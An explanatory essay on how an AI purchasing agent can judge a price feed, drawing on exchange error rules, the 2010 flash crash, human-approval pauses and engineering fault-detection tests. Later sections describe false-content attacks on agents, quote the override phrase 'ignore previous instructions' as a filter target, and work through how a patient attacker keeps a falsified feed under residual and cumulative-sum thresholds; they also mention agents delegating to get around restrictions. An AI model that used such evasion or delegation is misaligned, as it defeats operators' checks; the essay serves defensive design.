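Unlike the daytime bands, these do not move during the session, and reaching one doesn't trigger an automatic pause. If orders keep arriving outside the bands, the main exchange may halt trading in the share until the overnight session ends. The exchanges acknowledged that the bands could interfere with price discovery, the process by which trading establishes a share's value, but expected them to have much effect on only a minority of shares. They plan to replace the bands with a version closer to the daytime system, possibly with moving limits. In *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned*, Clancy (2026) reported criticism of fixed limits from participants in a roundtable, who thought proposed restrictions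 could leave stocks trading at unrealistic values.

The new bands also bring back the overlap that the 2022 reform removed from the daytime. If both overnight reference prices for the share that last sold for $40 are also $40, the lower band is $32. The system would then allow a sale at $34, even though that is 15% from the last sale and past the 10% limit for cancelling trades at night. Nasdaq intends to rely on its clearly erroneous rules during the night session, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026). If it applies the same night-time percentages as FINRA, an officer may cancel purchases between $32 and $36 even though the bands permitted them.

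### Options and futures

The last sale is a poor reference for an option, a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell something at a set price. A popular share has thousands of options, and many go for hours without a trade. US options exchanges therefore compare a disputed trade with a "theoretical price". This is usually the highest bid just before the trade if the disputed trade was a sale, or the lowest offer if it was a purchase. If there was no usable quotation, the exchange has to determine a value some other way, for example with a pricing model.

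The limits are set in dollars. For an option worth between $2 and $5, a trade is an obvious error if its price is off by at least 40 cents. When both parties are professionals, the exchange often corrects the price instead of cancelling the trade, which avoids undoing a purchase after the buyer has resold the option.

CME Group, which runs the largest US futures exchanges, publishes a "non-reviewable range" for each contract. A trade inside that range stands even if it was plainly a mistake. If a trade falls outside the range, CME may cancel it or move its price to the edge of the range. Staff position the range by estimating what the contract was worth immediately before the trade, and they may consult the last sale, current bids and offers, and the prices of related contracts.

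Neither market has eliminated judgment. The rules set how large an error must be before a trade can be cancelled, but when the last sale is no use, someone still has to work out the price from which to measure the error. An operator who wants an agent to follow fixed limits has to specify that price as carefully as the percentage. If the agent estimates the price from whatever it knows about oil, it is still weighing evidence rather than following a fixed limit.

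### Ignoring another exchange's quotations

All these rules are based on a price's distance from another price, but one US rule depends on the condition of the source. eCFR's *§ 242.611 Order protection rule*, usually known as Rule 611 of Regulation NMS, requires each trading venue to have procedures to prevent "trade-throughs", trades at a worse price than another venue's best protected quotation. If NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange, offers a share at $40.00, a customer should not normally be charged $40.05 for one on Nasdaq. Each venue therefore has to respect its competitors' quotations, much as an agent has to respect its designated source.

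The "self-help" exception lets a venue ignore a competitor experiencing "a failure, material delay, or malfunction of its systems or equipment". When the SEC adopted the rule in 2005, its practical test for delay was whether the other venue repeatedly failed to respond to orders within one second. The SEC also expected the complaining venue to check whether its own systems were causing the problem.

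The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Rule 611 and Rule 610* (2008) states that a venue invoking the self-help exception must immediately notify the venue it is bypassing, and that every automated venue should assign staff to watch for such notices. The guidance puts the first duty on the failing venue, which must label its quotations as manual when it can't update them or respond to orders automatically. The label removes the quotations' protection, so other venues can bypass them without invoking the exception. If the official network that distributes quotations fails, venues no longer have to respect quotations for the affected shares.

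None of Rule 611's exceptions allows a venue to ignore a single quotation because it looks implausible. The closest exception covers a "crossed" market, where one protected bid is higher than another protected offer, which suggests that at least one of them is out of date. Otherwise, a venue must base its distrust on how the other venue behaves.

This translates well to AI agents. An operator could tell the oil buyer to check its own connection after three late updates, then stop relying on the feed and notify the publisher at once. These instructions would catch a frozen feed if its timestamps are accurate, but not a wrong price that arrives on time.

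Self-help goes further than a hold, however, because the venue keeps trading on the prices that remain. In May 2010, Nasdaq and BATS, another exchange, both declared self-help against NYSE Arca a few minutes before the steepest falls, after Arca had been slow to answer their orders. They stopped sending orders to Arca, which cut their customers off from any buyers still there. Regulators who later investigated the crash did not treat these declarations as a main cause. Still, Arca's slowness did not show that prices on the other venues were good, and for some shares that afternoon they were terrible.

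The exception may not last much longer. On 11 June 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 611, according to Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026). Without the rule, venues would have no duty to respect each other's quotations, so they would not need an exception. Gayed reported in October that a senior SEC official expected the rule to end in the first quarter of 2027 (*The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*, 2026).

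### When the official limits were wrong

On the morning of 3 June 2024, the official data processor for shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) published incorrect price bands. Its operators later said a new software release might have caused the problem. The incorrect bands set off false alarms that paused trading in dozens of securities, and within the same hour they let through trades that correct bands would have blocked. Class A shares of Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, traded at $185.10 that morning after closing at $627,400 on the previous trading day.

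The older remedy still worked, and NYSE cancelled the Berkshire trades at or below $603,718.30 during the worst minute or so. That figure is exactly 3% below $622,390, and 3% is the limit for a share above $50 during normal hours when the bands do not cover it. A 5% or 10% limit would not give a reference price in whole cents. NYSE therefore very likely measured from $622,390, although the arithmetic alone can't prove it.

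The choice of 3% is debatable. Under FINRA's version of the rule, if bands are unavailable, the officer applies the percentages from the band system, which are 5% or 10% for an expensive share. The 3% limit is for shares outside the band system, and FINRA's 2022 filing lists "some issue with processing the price bands" as one way a share can end up there. Bands that exist but are wrong don't clearly fit either description. The choice made no difference at $185.10, but a sale at $600,000, about 3.6% below the reference price, would have been void under the 3% limit and valid under the 5% or 10% limit. Gur's objection to lists of exceptions applies here too, because the rule covers missing bands but does not clearly cover wrong ones.

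Cancellation also did not help people who acted on the false price but whose orders went through at a much higher one. Interactive Brokers, a US broker, told investors that some of its customers saw Berkshire at about $185 and sent orders during the halt to buy at whatever the market price was when trading resumed. Those orders went through at prices as high as $741,971.39 a share, and NYSE refused to cancel them. Interactive Brokers took over many of the trades and lost about $48 million. A customer who had set a maximum price of $200 would have avoided any loss because the order would not have gone through.

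## The case for stopping: the flash crash of May 2010

Interactive Brokers' customers sent their Berkshire orders during the halt. If they had waited a few more minutes and looked at the new price, they would have lost nothing. An agent that can't tell whether its data is wrong should likewise pause and ask, because it can resume at any time but usually can't take back a trade.

The agent doesn't need a precise estimate of how likely an error is. If *p* is the probability that the $850 reading is false, buying now costs the manufacturer *p* × $60,000 on average. Asking first costs it (1 − *p*) × *D* on average, where *D* is the cost of the delay if the price is real. If *D* is $2,000, because oil may become slightly more expensive while the purchasing manager checks, asking is cheaper whenever *p* is above about 3%. When a feed that has been steady for weeks suddenly falls 15%, the probability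 of an error is probably higher than that.

This calculation assumes that the manager can find out the truth and that pausing doesn't move the price. Both assumptions failed on 6 May 2010, when many trading firms paused within minutes of each other.

### From 2:32 to 3:00 p.m.

Share prices were already falling that day because investors feared that a European government would default. The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. Outstanding orders to buy E-Minis had been falling for hours, from about 100,000 contracts that morning to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon, according to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010) by Gregg Berman, an SEC adviser who worked on the official investigation.

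At 2:32 p.m. a fund manager, which the press widely identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes. The same firm had once taken five hours over a sale of at least this size, working partly by hand, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

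High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them, often to each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. This trading raised the volume, and the fund manager's program responded to higher volume by selling faster. The volume figure was accurate, but it no longer reflected how many contracts other investors wanted, so the program followed its instructions and kept selling as the market collapsed. An instruction to stop after a steep fall in price would have slowed it down.

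The E-Mini fell about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44. Orders to buy dropped from 15,000 contracts at 2:40 to about 1,000 some four minutes later. The price fell another 1.7% in about 15 seconds, and at 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME, where the E-Mini trades, halted trading for five seconds. Prices soon steadied and then rose, and by 2:55 the E-Mini was back at its level before the crash. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, even as prices were rising.

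Many individual shares reached their lowest prices after the halt. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50, as Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin recount in *The Flash Crash* (2016). Penny prices were possible because market makers, firms that commit to keep offering to buy and sell, had entered token offers they never expected anyone to accept. Once the serious offers were gone, sell orders were matched with the token ones.

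Most prices had largely recovered by 3:00. Investors traded about 2 billion shares between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 98% of them within 10% of their 2:40 price. The rest, up to 40 million shares, traded further from that price.

### What trading firms told investigators

SEC teams spent the summer interviewing market makers, high-frequency traders, brokers and asset managers. Firms told them that they had chosen to pull back because prices were moving too fast and they were reaching their limits on losses, on the size of their positions and on what their computers could handle. The teams had expected to hear more about the exchanges' differing rules, including self-help.

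Some firms' systems had shut down automatically, and their staff had to decide whether to restart them. FOW quotes the official list of what they considered, which includes whether the price moves could be "an artifact of erroneous data" and whether the exchanges would later cancel only one side of a firm's trades. The second was a real danger while nobody knew of the 60% cut-off. Several firms also feared that there had been a catastrophe they had not heard about, because so many kinds of securities were falling together.

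Berman said that if the prices came from a data problem, the firms couldn't trade on them, and if the prices were real, the firms didn't necessarily want to. Finding out which was true would therefore not have brought all of them back to the market. Asking is worth more to an agent whose decision depends on the answer, such as the oil buyer, which wants 400 tonnes if the $850 price is real and none if it isn't.

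Trading in Procter & Gamble, the maker of household goods, shows how many buyers had left the market. In one minute the share went from being down 23% to being down 36%, its lowest point that afternoon, and investors traded almost 500,000 shares in the minute of the low. Berman could understand a single 36% drop, perhaps after sudden news or a technical glitch, but not a fall of that size spread over several minutes. He estimated that about $25 million would have bought the shares on sale at the 23% discount, but nobody in the market offered it. The price rose more than 25% in the next five minutes.

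This was a bargain in hindsight, but a firm that took it would have been down a further 17% within about a minute and could not have known that the fall was nearly over. A firm close to its loss limit had good reason to stay out even if it fully trusted the price.

The prices were mostly real, at least in the futures market. In testimony a few days later, CME Group (2010) said that its preliminary review had found no trading that appeared erroneous, and that no participant had reported trades made in error. In shares too, the absurd prices generally came from actual trades, though the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme ones. To the extent that firms stopped because they suspected their data, many of their holds were false alarms, though reasonable ones given what the firms could see.

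### When many firms stop at once

A market maker that pauses withdraws its offers to buy as well as its offers to sell. In a calm market, the effects of the two withdrawals would roughly balance. On 6 May most participants wanted to sell, so the missing offers to buy mattered far more. Each remaining buyer had to either buy more or let the price fall until someone else was willing to buy.

Many brokers and dealers normally fill small investors' orders themselves, away from the exchanges. When they paused this practice that afternoon, they sent the orders to the exchanges to compete with everyone else's for the few remaining offers. This reduced each firm's own risk but added sellers to the exchanges just as buyers were leaving.

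The New York Stock Exchange briefly restricted trading in shares that moved too quickly, and it restricted many that afternoon. Firms told the SEC that they could still trade, but the number of restrictions worried them because it suggested a very volatile market. For a firm wondering whether to stop, the fact that others had slowed down could be another reason to do so.

Aldrich and colleagues built a simulation that shows how a shortage of ordinary traders can produce a crash without any news. At each step, either an ordinary trader or one of two high-frequency programs acts. The ordinary trader buys, sells or posts an offer at random. The programs do the same unless the price has moved two steps in the same direction, in which case they trade in that direction and push it further. They ran each version 100 times, with each run representing about 17 minutes, and counted a price move of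 more than 5% within a minute as a crash. They then repeated the runs with extra selling to represent the fund manager's order.

| Chance that an ordinary trader acts at each step | Runs with a crash | Runs with a crash, with extra selling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 2% |
| 70% | 11% | 22% |
| 60% | 45% | 54% |
| 40% | 62% | 76% |
| 10% | 80% | 92% |

The extra selling makes crashes more common, but the number of ordinary traders matters much more. This result doesn't prove that firms' pauses caused the real crash. Aldrich and colleagues set the share of ordinary traders themselves, so the model doesn't explain why anyone would leave. Its high-frequency programs also keep trading throughout, whereas Berman found that high-frequency activity in shares fell considerably after 2:45.

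Staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises US futures markets, reached a similar conclusion from the interviews. They found that one firm's withdrawal may make little difference to a market, but many withdrawals at once can start a crisis. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their final findings to 30 September 2010.

A single food manufacturer buys too little oil for its pause to affect the price. But if a thousand companies run agents built on the same language model, with the same instruction to stop after a 15% fall, the agents will all stop buying in the same minute. Their distrust of the price might then make it fall further.

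### Why the five-second halt worked differently

CME handled almost all trading in S&P 500 futures, so its five-second pause in effect halted the whole market, as Noll (2010), a Nasdaq executive, told a US Senate committee that May. During the pause, the fund manager's program could not sell and the high-frequency traders could not pass contracts to each other, while buyers had a chance to return before the next trade.

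Berman compared the difference to a stadium, where everyone can see the field if the whole crowd stands or the whole crowd sits, but not if half stand and half sit. Trading firms had paused at different times and for different reasons, so a firm that stayed in the market had fewer and fewer other buyers to help absorb the selling.

Regulators adopted a similar coordinated halt for individual shares. From June 2010, if a share in the S&P 500 moved 10% within five minutes, every US exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes. The SEC said pausing a share on all markets at once would give buyers and sellers time to trade at rational prices. Berman reported in October that the rule had halted trading in about a dozen shares. The exchanges later replaced it with price bands.

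The evidence that CME's halt ended the crash is weaker than the timing suggests. Aldrich and colleagues studied how Nasdaq orders for SPY, a fund that holds the S&P 500's shares and trades like a share itself, responded to price changes in E-Mini futures. Until the halt, those orders changed within about 8 milliseconds of a move in the futures price, as they normally did. The connection then disappeared until about 2:55. For roughly three minutes during the recovery, traders paid noticeably more for SPY than the futures price implied. CME's halt had coordinated the futures traders, but the shares and funds linked to those futures had kept trading.

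### Late trade reports

Firms that distrusted their data were partly right, because some of it was stale. US stock exchanges send their trades to a shared public feed, and brokers and dealers add the trades they make away from the exchanges. These off-exchange trades were 18% of SPY's volume that day. Aldrich and colleagues found that some trade reports began to arrive late at 2:42:45, close to the start of the steepest fall. The delay grew steadily, reaching 90 seconds at 2:46:18.

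At that moment the late reports began to carry an out-of-sequence label. FINRA's rules at the time gave firms 90 seconds to report a trade, so a report delayed by 80 seconds needed no label. Old prices had therefore looked like current ones for about three and a half minutes. Because the market was falling, the old prices were higher than the true price, and the feed alternated between the two.

To check how unusual this was, Aldrich and colleagues divided the day into quarter-seconds and counted those in which SPY's highest and lowest reported prices differed by more than 50 cents. They found 878 on 6 May, all after the delays began. None of the 33 other days in their sample had more than one.

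Aldrich and colleagues offer two explanations of how the delayed trade reports were related to the crash. The delay may have been a symptom, if trading was so fast that some firms fell behind with their reports. Or it may have been a cause, if high-frequency traders saw prices flicker in the feed, could not tell which was right and stopped buying until the flickering ended. If the delay was a cause, CME's halt may have helped only indirectly, by prompting the firms with late reports to stop trading for a few seconds, which cleared the old prices from the feed. They note that the market did not clearly turn upwards until about 15 seconds after futures trading resumed, when the late reports also paused. They call these observations "preliminary and tenuous", partly because they don't know which feeds the trading programs used.

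According to the timings given, the market had turned about half a minute before the labels appeared. So the labels can't have started the recovery, although the pause in late reports might have.

The official investigation suggests that the delay was a symptom of the crash. The SEC and CFTC staffs concluded that data delays did not seem to have been the primary factor. In Berman's interviews, some firms had noticed delays on the public feed, but most of those that provided offers to buy and sell relied on private feeds directly from the exchanges, which helps to explain the staffs' conclusion. The question isn't completely settled, because the staffs published their findings more than five years before Aldrich and colleagues described these particular delays. Late reports could have unsettled a firm that checked its private feed against the public one, since the two would have disagreed.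 The staffs accepted that uncertainty about data can strongly affect what traders do.

Aldrich and colleagues found no sign that anyone had broken the reporting rules. A source can follow the rules and still send prices that are a minute old, so an agent that waits for the source to label stale data will miss any delay the rules allow. FINRA cut the reporting limit to 30 seconds later in 2010 and to 10 seconds in 2013.

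In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. Aldrich and colleagues estimated that adding 2,400 contracts, a typical amount for these orders, lowered the price by at most 0.000135% over the next five seconds, whereas the price fell about 5% before the halt. They concluded that Sarao's orders very probably did not cause the crash, though they could not rule out that some program had reacted to the orders.

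### What a good pause needs

An agent needs a trigger for pausing. CME's safeguard could act within seconds because it did not depend on anyone knowing why the price was falling. A trigger for a pause can be less precise than a limit for cancelling a trade, because crossing it only causes a delay. In October 2026 a global financial watchdog said that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an AI agent must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). For the oil buyer, a risk-based trigger could stop an order for 400 tonnes after a 15% fall but not an order for a single drum.

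The pause also needs a time limit. CME's lasted five seconds and the later halts in individual shares lasted five minutes, so everyone knew when trading would resume. Five seconds is too short for most people to reconsider anything, so the benefit probably came from programs resetting themselves and new orders arriving. The oil buyer might need an hour, and its operator has to decide in advance what happens if nobody replies. If the agent buys anyway, an unanswered message counts as approval, and the pause only delays the effect of a missed fault. If it drops the order, the company can lose $60,000 because a manager was briefly away.

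The person the agent asks must be able to learn something the agent doesn't know. In 2010 the traders who had to restart their firms' systems were mostly looking at the same alarming prices as the systems. Even the SEC didn't finish gathering the exchanges' order records into one database until mid-August. Berman argued for a permanent record of this kind partly because he thought it would lead to sturdier systems, which firms would trust more during extreme events. A purchasing manager can check more easily, by phoning a supplier.

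Regulators disagree about how much to rely on a human in the loop. Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, have questioned the value of this safeguard and suggested that it is more important for firms to retain overall accountability (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). Hong Kong's securities regulator plans guidance on AI agents that preserves both human accountability and human oversight throughout their work (Srinivasan, 2026, *SFC to issue new guidance for agentic AI on rising tech adoption*). The flash crash gives some support to the doubters, since the firms had people available who often chose to stay out of the market.

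Finally, the agent needs a safe state to wait in. An oil buyer can easily stop when its tanks are full and no order is in progress, but if it has already hired a tanker, a pause leaves the company paying for an empty ship. Traders who profit from price differences between markets face this problem constantly. They buy in one market and sell in another, so pausing between the purchase and the sale exposes them to any further fall in price.

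The Bank of England is exploring "kill switches" for AI trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). It may have time to work out the details, since human traders think AI agents are a long way from replacing them, partly because an agent might go rogue, as St. Clair reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026). One detail to settle is what a switch should do when an agent has bought futures but not yet sold the matching shares. If it simply cuts the agent off, the firm still owns the futures, and someone has to sell them in the same market that caused the alarm.

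## The case for weighing the evidence: methods of fault detection

If an aeroplane's speed sensor starts to give odd readings in flight, the autopilot can't safely pause while somebody inspects it, so engineers have developed ways to judge an instrument while still relying on it. Under this approach, an AI agent should treat a designated source as a very good sensor, relying on it heavily because it is usually right, but less when other evidence contradicts it.

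The standard way to combine two estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, which is the average of its squared errors. Suppose the oil-buying agent forecasts a price of $1,000, as it has for weeks. Its forecasts are typically off by just under $10 and the feed is typically off by $1, so their variances are about 99 and 1. The feed gets 99% of the weight. The combined estimate for Tuesday is therefore $851.50, and the agent buys the oil.

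Averaging gives the manufacturer almost no protection here, because those weights apply to a working feed. The agent has to notice that the feed may have stopped working and cut the feed's weight, to zero if necessary. Raz's warning still applies, because the agent may do this when the feed is right.

### What AI developers say about tool data

Anthropic's advice to trust an established tool "unless there's clear evidence it is faulty" resembles the engineers' approach, since the tool starts with a high weight and can lose it. But Anthropic doesn't define clear evidence or explain what a model should do after finding it. The same guidance covers reports from other copies of the model, so if one copy reads the feed and passes the price to a second, the second should treat that price as information to evaluate.

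Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, since rules often fail in situations that nobody anticipated. It sees a stronger case for rules when errors would have severe consequences, when a model's judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. An agent that can spend $400,000 based on one number arguably meets all three conditions. Fault-detection tests suit such an agent well because they weigh evidence by a formula that the operator can fix in advance.

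OpenAI was more suspicious at first. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes the first version, from 2024, in which tool outputs "are assumed to contain untrusted data". That assumption helps protect the model from hidden commands but gives it no way to judge whether a price is correct.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec, published on 29 October 2026, goes further. It has a new section on context of all kinds, including tool results, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Under this section, a model should not use context "merely because it is available", and should weigh its usefulness against risks such as staleness and misreading. In OpenAI's example, an agent pays bills automatically but asks before paying one whose bank details have changed. An account number doesn't look implausible by itself, so the agent can notice the change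 only by comparing the new number with the old one.

Mowshowitz found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged" in this version, although its list of risks now includes manipulation by third parties. The update also forbids a model from delegating to get around a restriction, so an agent restricted to one feed can't have a second agent look up the price elsewhere.

None of this guarantees that a given model will check a given reading. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models do not yet fully behave as the Model Spec describes, partly because training can never cover every situation.

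### Looking for false content as well as hidden commands

Schlichtkrull's example of the airline tickets showed that an attack does not need a hidden command. A security filter that searches a tool's output for text such as "ignore previous instructions" will not detect a false price. The agent cannot rely on style either, because false claims can look exactly like true ones, so it needs evidence from outside the document.

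Schlichtkrull proposes that agents borrow the procedure of automated fact-checking:

1. Decide which claims are worth checking, given the stakes and the cost of a search.
2. Look for evidence that supports or contradicts the claim.
3. Examine how reliable each source is.
4. Decide whether to believe the claim, with a defined response for missing or conflicting evidence.
5. Explain the decision to the user.

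Before ordering 400 tonnes, the oil buyer would search for news of a harvest or a tax change, consider who published it, and report its conclusion to the purchasing manager. An agent allowed to read only one feed would have to stop after the first step.

Schlichtkrull acknowledges that the best fact-checking systems correctly verify only 60–65% of real-world claims, and that an attacker can plant false evidence where those systems will look. Some fraudsters build up a good reputation before they exploit it, which makes a source's track record less reassuring. Fake charities also exploit the hours after a disaster, when donors want to give at once and nobody has yet published reliable evidence. In Schlichtkrull's simulations, refutations and warnings about sources made models much less likely to pass on false documents, but the experimenter supplied the refutations and warnings, so the models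 didn't have to find any evidence themselves.

Numbers are easier to check than most claims. A price has an expected value and a typical error, which a news story about a harvest lacks, and engineers have built several tests on these two properties.

### Range, freshness and internal consistency

The simplest checks need neither a forecast nor a second source. A range check compares the reading with limits that the operator sets, such as above zero and below $5,000 a tonne. It catches a missing decimal point or a negative price.

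A freshness check compares a reading's timestamp with the agent's clock. If a price feed should update every minute, the agent can reject a price that is ten minutes old. The timestamp must record when the price was measured, because a server that sends an old file may stamp it with the time of sending. Repeated values can also indicate a fault. If a live price stays the same between updates 20% of the time, and each update is independent of the last, the chance of ten repeats in a row is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Ten repeats are normal when the market is closed, so the agent also needs to know the trading hours.

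Internal consistency means that parts of the same message agree. For example, the price per tonne should be a thousand times the price per kilogram, and the highest bid from a buyer should be below the lowest offer from a seller. These checks can expose a conversion mistake even when every figure is within its expected range.

A fresh reading of $850 with the correct labels passes all of these checks. The checks also depend on the rest of the message being intact when the price is corrupted. An intruder who controls the feed can write any timestamp and adjust the price per kilogram to match. A digital signature, a code that only the publisher can produce, would show that nobody altered the message on its way to the agent, but a publisher can sign a wrong price.

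### Comparing a reading with a forecast

Engineers call the gap between a reading and its forecast the residual. A gap of $20 means little for a price that jumps about and a lot for one that barely moves, so the residual test divides the squared gap by its expected variance:

test value = (reading − forecast)² / expected variance of the gap

Suppose the forecast is 100, the reading is 104 and the variance is 2. The squared gap is 16, and dividing it by the variance gives a test value of 8. If the sensor and the forecast are both working, and their errors follow a bell curve, the test value exceeds 3.84 for 5% of readings and 10.83 for 0.1%, so this reading fails a 5% test but passes a 0.1% test. A gap at least this large would occur by chance roughly once in 200 readings.

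A feed that updates every minute produces 1,440 readings a day, so the 5% test would cause about 72 false alarms daily, and the 0.1% test between one and two. But the stricter test is also more likely to miss a real fault. If a fault adds 4 to every reading in this example, the 5% test has an 81% chance of catching it on any one reading, and the 0.1% test has only a 32% chance.

For the oil buyer, the variances of the feed and the forecast add up to 100. Tuesday's gap is $150, so the test value is 150² / 100 = 225, and the reading fails either test by a wide margin. This shows only that the reading and the forecast are inconsistent, and the forecast may be the one that is wrong.

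The result depends on the assumed variance. If the operator had assumed typical gaps of $100 instead of $10, the same reading would score 2.25 and pass. Real prices also make large moves more often than the bell curve implies, so a test value of 225 is weaker evidence of an error than it seems. A frozen feed can also pass easily, because an agent that forecasts no change and receives the same old price again finds a gap of zero.

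### Adding up small gaps

Some faults grow gradually. A thermometer's calibration drifts, or a publisher averages price quotes from several sellers and the expensive sellers drop out one at a time. Each reading is close to the last, so none fails the residual test.

The statistician E. S. Page published a remedy in 1954, the cumulative-sum test. It keeps a running total of gaps in one direction. For a falling price, the agent updates the total after each reading:

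new total = max(0, old total + gap / typical gap − allowance)

For each reading, the agent subtracts the reading from the forecast, then subtracts an allowance chosen by the operator, and adds the result to a running total. The allowance means that ordinary movements tend to cancel out. The total never goes below zero, and the agent raises an alarm when it passes a limit.

Suppose the agent uses the previous reading as its forecast, the typical gap is $10, and a fault takes $5 off the price at every update. The residual test gives 25 / 100 = 0.25, far below the threshold of 3.84. With an allowance of 0.25, the cumulative-sum test adds 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per reading. If the limit is 5 and the price doesn't otherwise move, this test raises an alarm on the 21st reading, when the feed shows $895. That is also the first price below $900, so an agent that runs the test before ordering stops just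 in time.

This limit is rather sensitive, so a working feed with random movements would set off a false alarm about every 140 readings. Raising the limit to 8 reduces that to about one every 740 readings, but then the agent doesn't detect the fault until the 33rd reading, at $835, twelve readings after it bought the oil.

The test assumes that gaps average zero when nothing is wrong, which is reasonable for a thermometer in a cold store. A declining market violates this assumption, so a real slide from $1,000 to $850 would trigger the same alarm as a fault.

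### The middle of three sensors

Forecasts can be wrong, so aircraft designers also install several sensors for the same quantity. With two sensors, a computer can detect a disagreement but can't identify the faulty one. If there are three, it can use the median reading.

If three oil feeds show $500, $995 and $1,002, their average is $832, low enough to trigger the purchase, while the median is $995. However wrong one feed is, the median stays within the range of the other two, so an attacker who controls the $500 feed can only move it between $995 and $1,002. The agent doesn't have to identify the faulty feed, estimate a variance or choose a threshold. In general, 2*f* + 1 sources are enough to tolerate *f* faulty ones.

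An attacker who controls two of the three feeds can set the median. A common-cause failure can also corrupt it, such as when two feeds copy a mistaken price from the same publisher. The method also works only if the sources measure the same thing at the same time. For example, the median of prices for crude oil, refined oil and bottled oil is useless to someone buying refined oil.

If the operator designates the median of three named feeds as the source from the start, the agent gets this method's protection while still following its instructions, and it doesn't need permission to substitute another price.

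### When several agents have to agree

The median works for one agent that reads all three feeds itself. The problem is harder when several agents have to agree on one price and a source can send them different prices. The manufacturer's purchasing agent might receive $850 while its budget agent receives $1,000.

Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease analysed this situation in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), which imagines generals, some of them traitors, who surround a city and communicate by messenger. The loyal generals must all adopt the same plan, and if their commander is loyal, it must be the commander's plan.

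Three participants are too few to guarantee agreement between the honest ones when one may send false information. Suppose the purchasing agent receives a price of $1,000 from the feed, and the budget agent reports that it received $850. Either the feed sent two different prices or the budget agent misreported the one it received, and the purchasing agent gets identical messages in both cases. It has to use the feed's $1,000 in case the budget agent's report is false. But if the feed sent two prices, the budget agent reasons the same way and uses $850, so the two agents disagree.

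Adding the agent that prices mayonnaise solves the problem. Each of the three agents tells the others what price it received, then adopts the majority price. If the feed sent $850 to one agent and $1,000 to the others, all three have the same list and choose $1,000. If one agent lies about what it received, each of the other two still has two honest reports, which is a majority. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that, in general, agreement without signatures requires more than three times as many participants as liars, so tolerating one liar takes at least four participants and tolerating two takes at least seven.

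Unforgeable signatures remove this requirement. If the feed signs its messages, two agents with different signed prices for the same moment can prove that the feed sent both. Honest participants can then agree no matter how many others lie.

Agents can agree on a wrong price. If a feed sends $850 to all of them, they will agree on $850, whatever oil costs. The result also assumes that messages arrive, that each recipient knows who sent them, and that a recipient can detect a missing one. It has modest practical use for a manufacturer with one purchasing agent, but if several agents rely on the same feed, they should compare what they received before any of them spends money.

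### Five satellites and six

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the travel times of radio signals. It must solve for four unknowns: its latitude, longitude and height, and the error in its clock. Signals from four satellites provide just enough information to do this. Even if one of the four measurements is badly wrong, the receiver can almost always find a position that fits them all perfectly, so it can't detect the error by checking whether the measurements agree.

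With a fifth satellite, one wrong measurement generally leaves no position that fits all five. The receiver finds the best fit and applies a version of the residual test to the remaining mismatch. It can detect a fault this way but can't identify the faulty satellite, because any four of the five measurements fit some position perfectly.

With six satellites, the receiver can leave out each one in turn and test the remaining five. Only the group without the faulty satellite gives measurements that agree, so the receiver drops that satellite. Aviation engineers call this family of methods receiver autonomous integrity monitoring. The basic version assumes that only one satellite is faulty and that the satellites are well spread across the sky. If they are bunched together, a large position error may produce only a small mismatch between the measurements.

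The same approach works wherever an agent has more readings than unknowns. Suppose the oil feed shows a dollar price of $850, a euro price of €850 and an exchange rate of 0.85 euros to the dollar. The euro price implies $1,000, so at least one of the three figures is wrong, but the agent can't tell which. An independent quotation of $1,000 would suggest that the dollar price is wrong, because the figures agree only if that price is left out. If the agent had only the $850 price, it couldn't check it, just as a receiver can't check a position calculated from only four satellites.

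### An attacker who moves slowly

A spoofer, someone who broadcasts false navigation signals, can imitate every satellite at once. If the false signals agree on one false position, the receiver finds no mismatch among them. It has to compare that position with something else, such as where the vehicle should be given its last position, speed and heading. This comparison is called a residual test, and a patient attacker can stay under its threshold.

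In the oil buyer example, where the typical gap is $10, the 5% residual test lets the price move by as much as $19.60 between readings. An attacker who controls the feed can lower the price by $19 at each update and reach $886 on the sixth, with a test value of 3.61 each time. The agent accepts each reading and bases its next forecast on it, so the false prices gradually move the reference value too.

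The cumulative-sum test slows the attacker down. With the more sensitive limit of 5, the agent stops at the 21st reading if the price falls by $5 per update. But if the attacker subtracts $4.85 per update instead, the 21st reading is about $898, the running total is only 4.9, and the agent orders 400 tonnes without an alarm. The extra fifteen updates could give someone time to notice if the feed updates daily, but they add only 15 minutes if it updates every minute.

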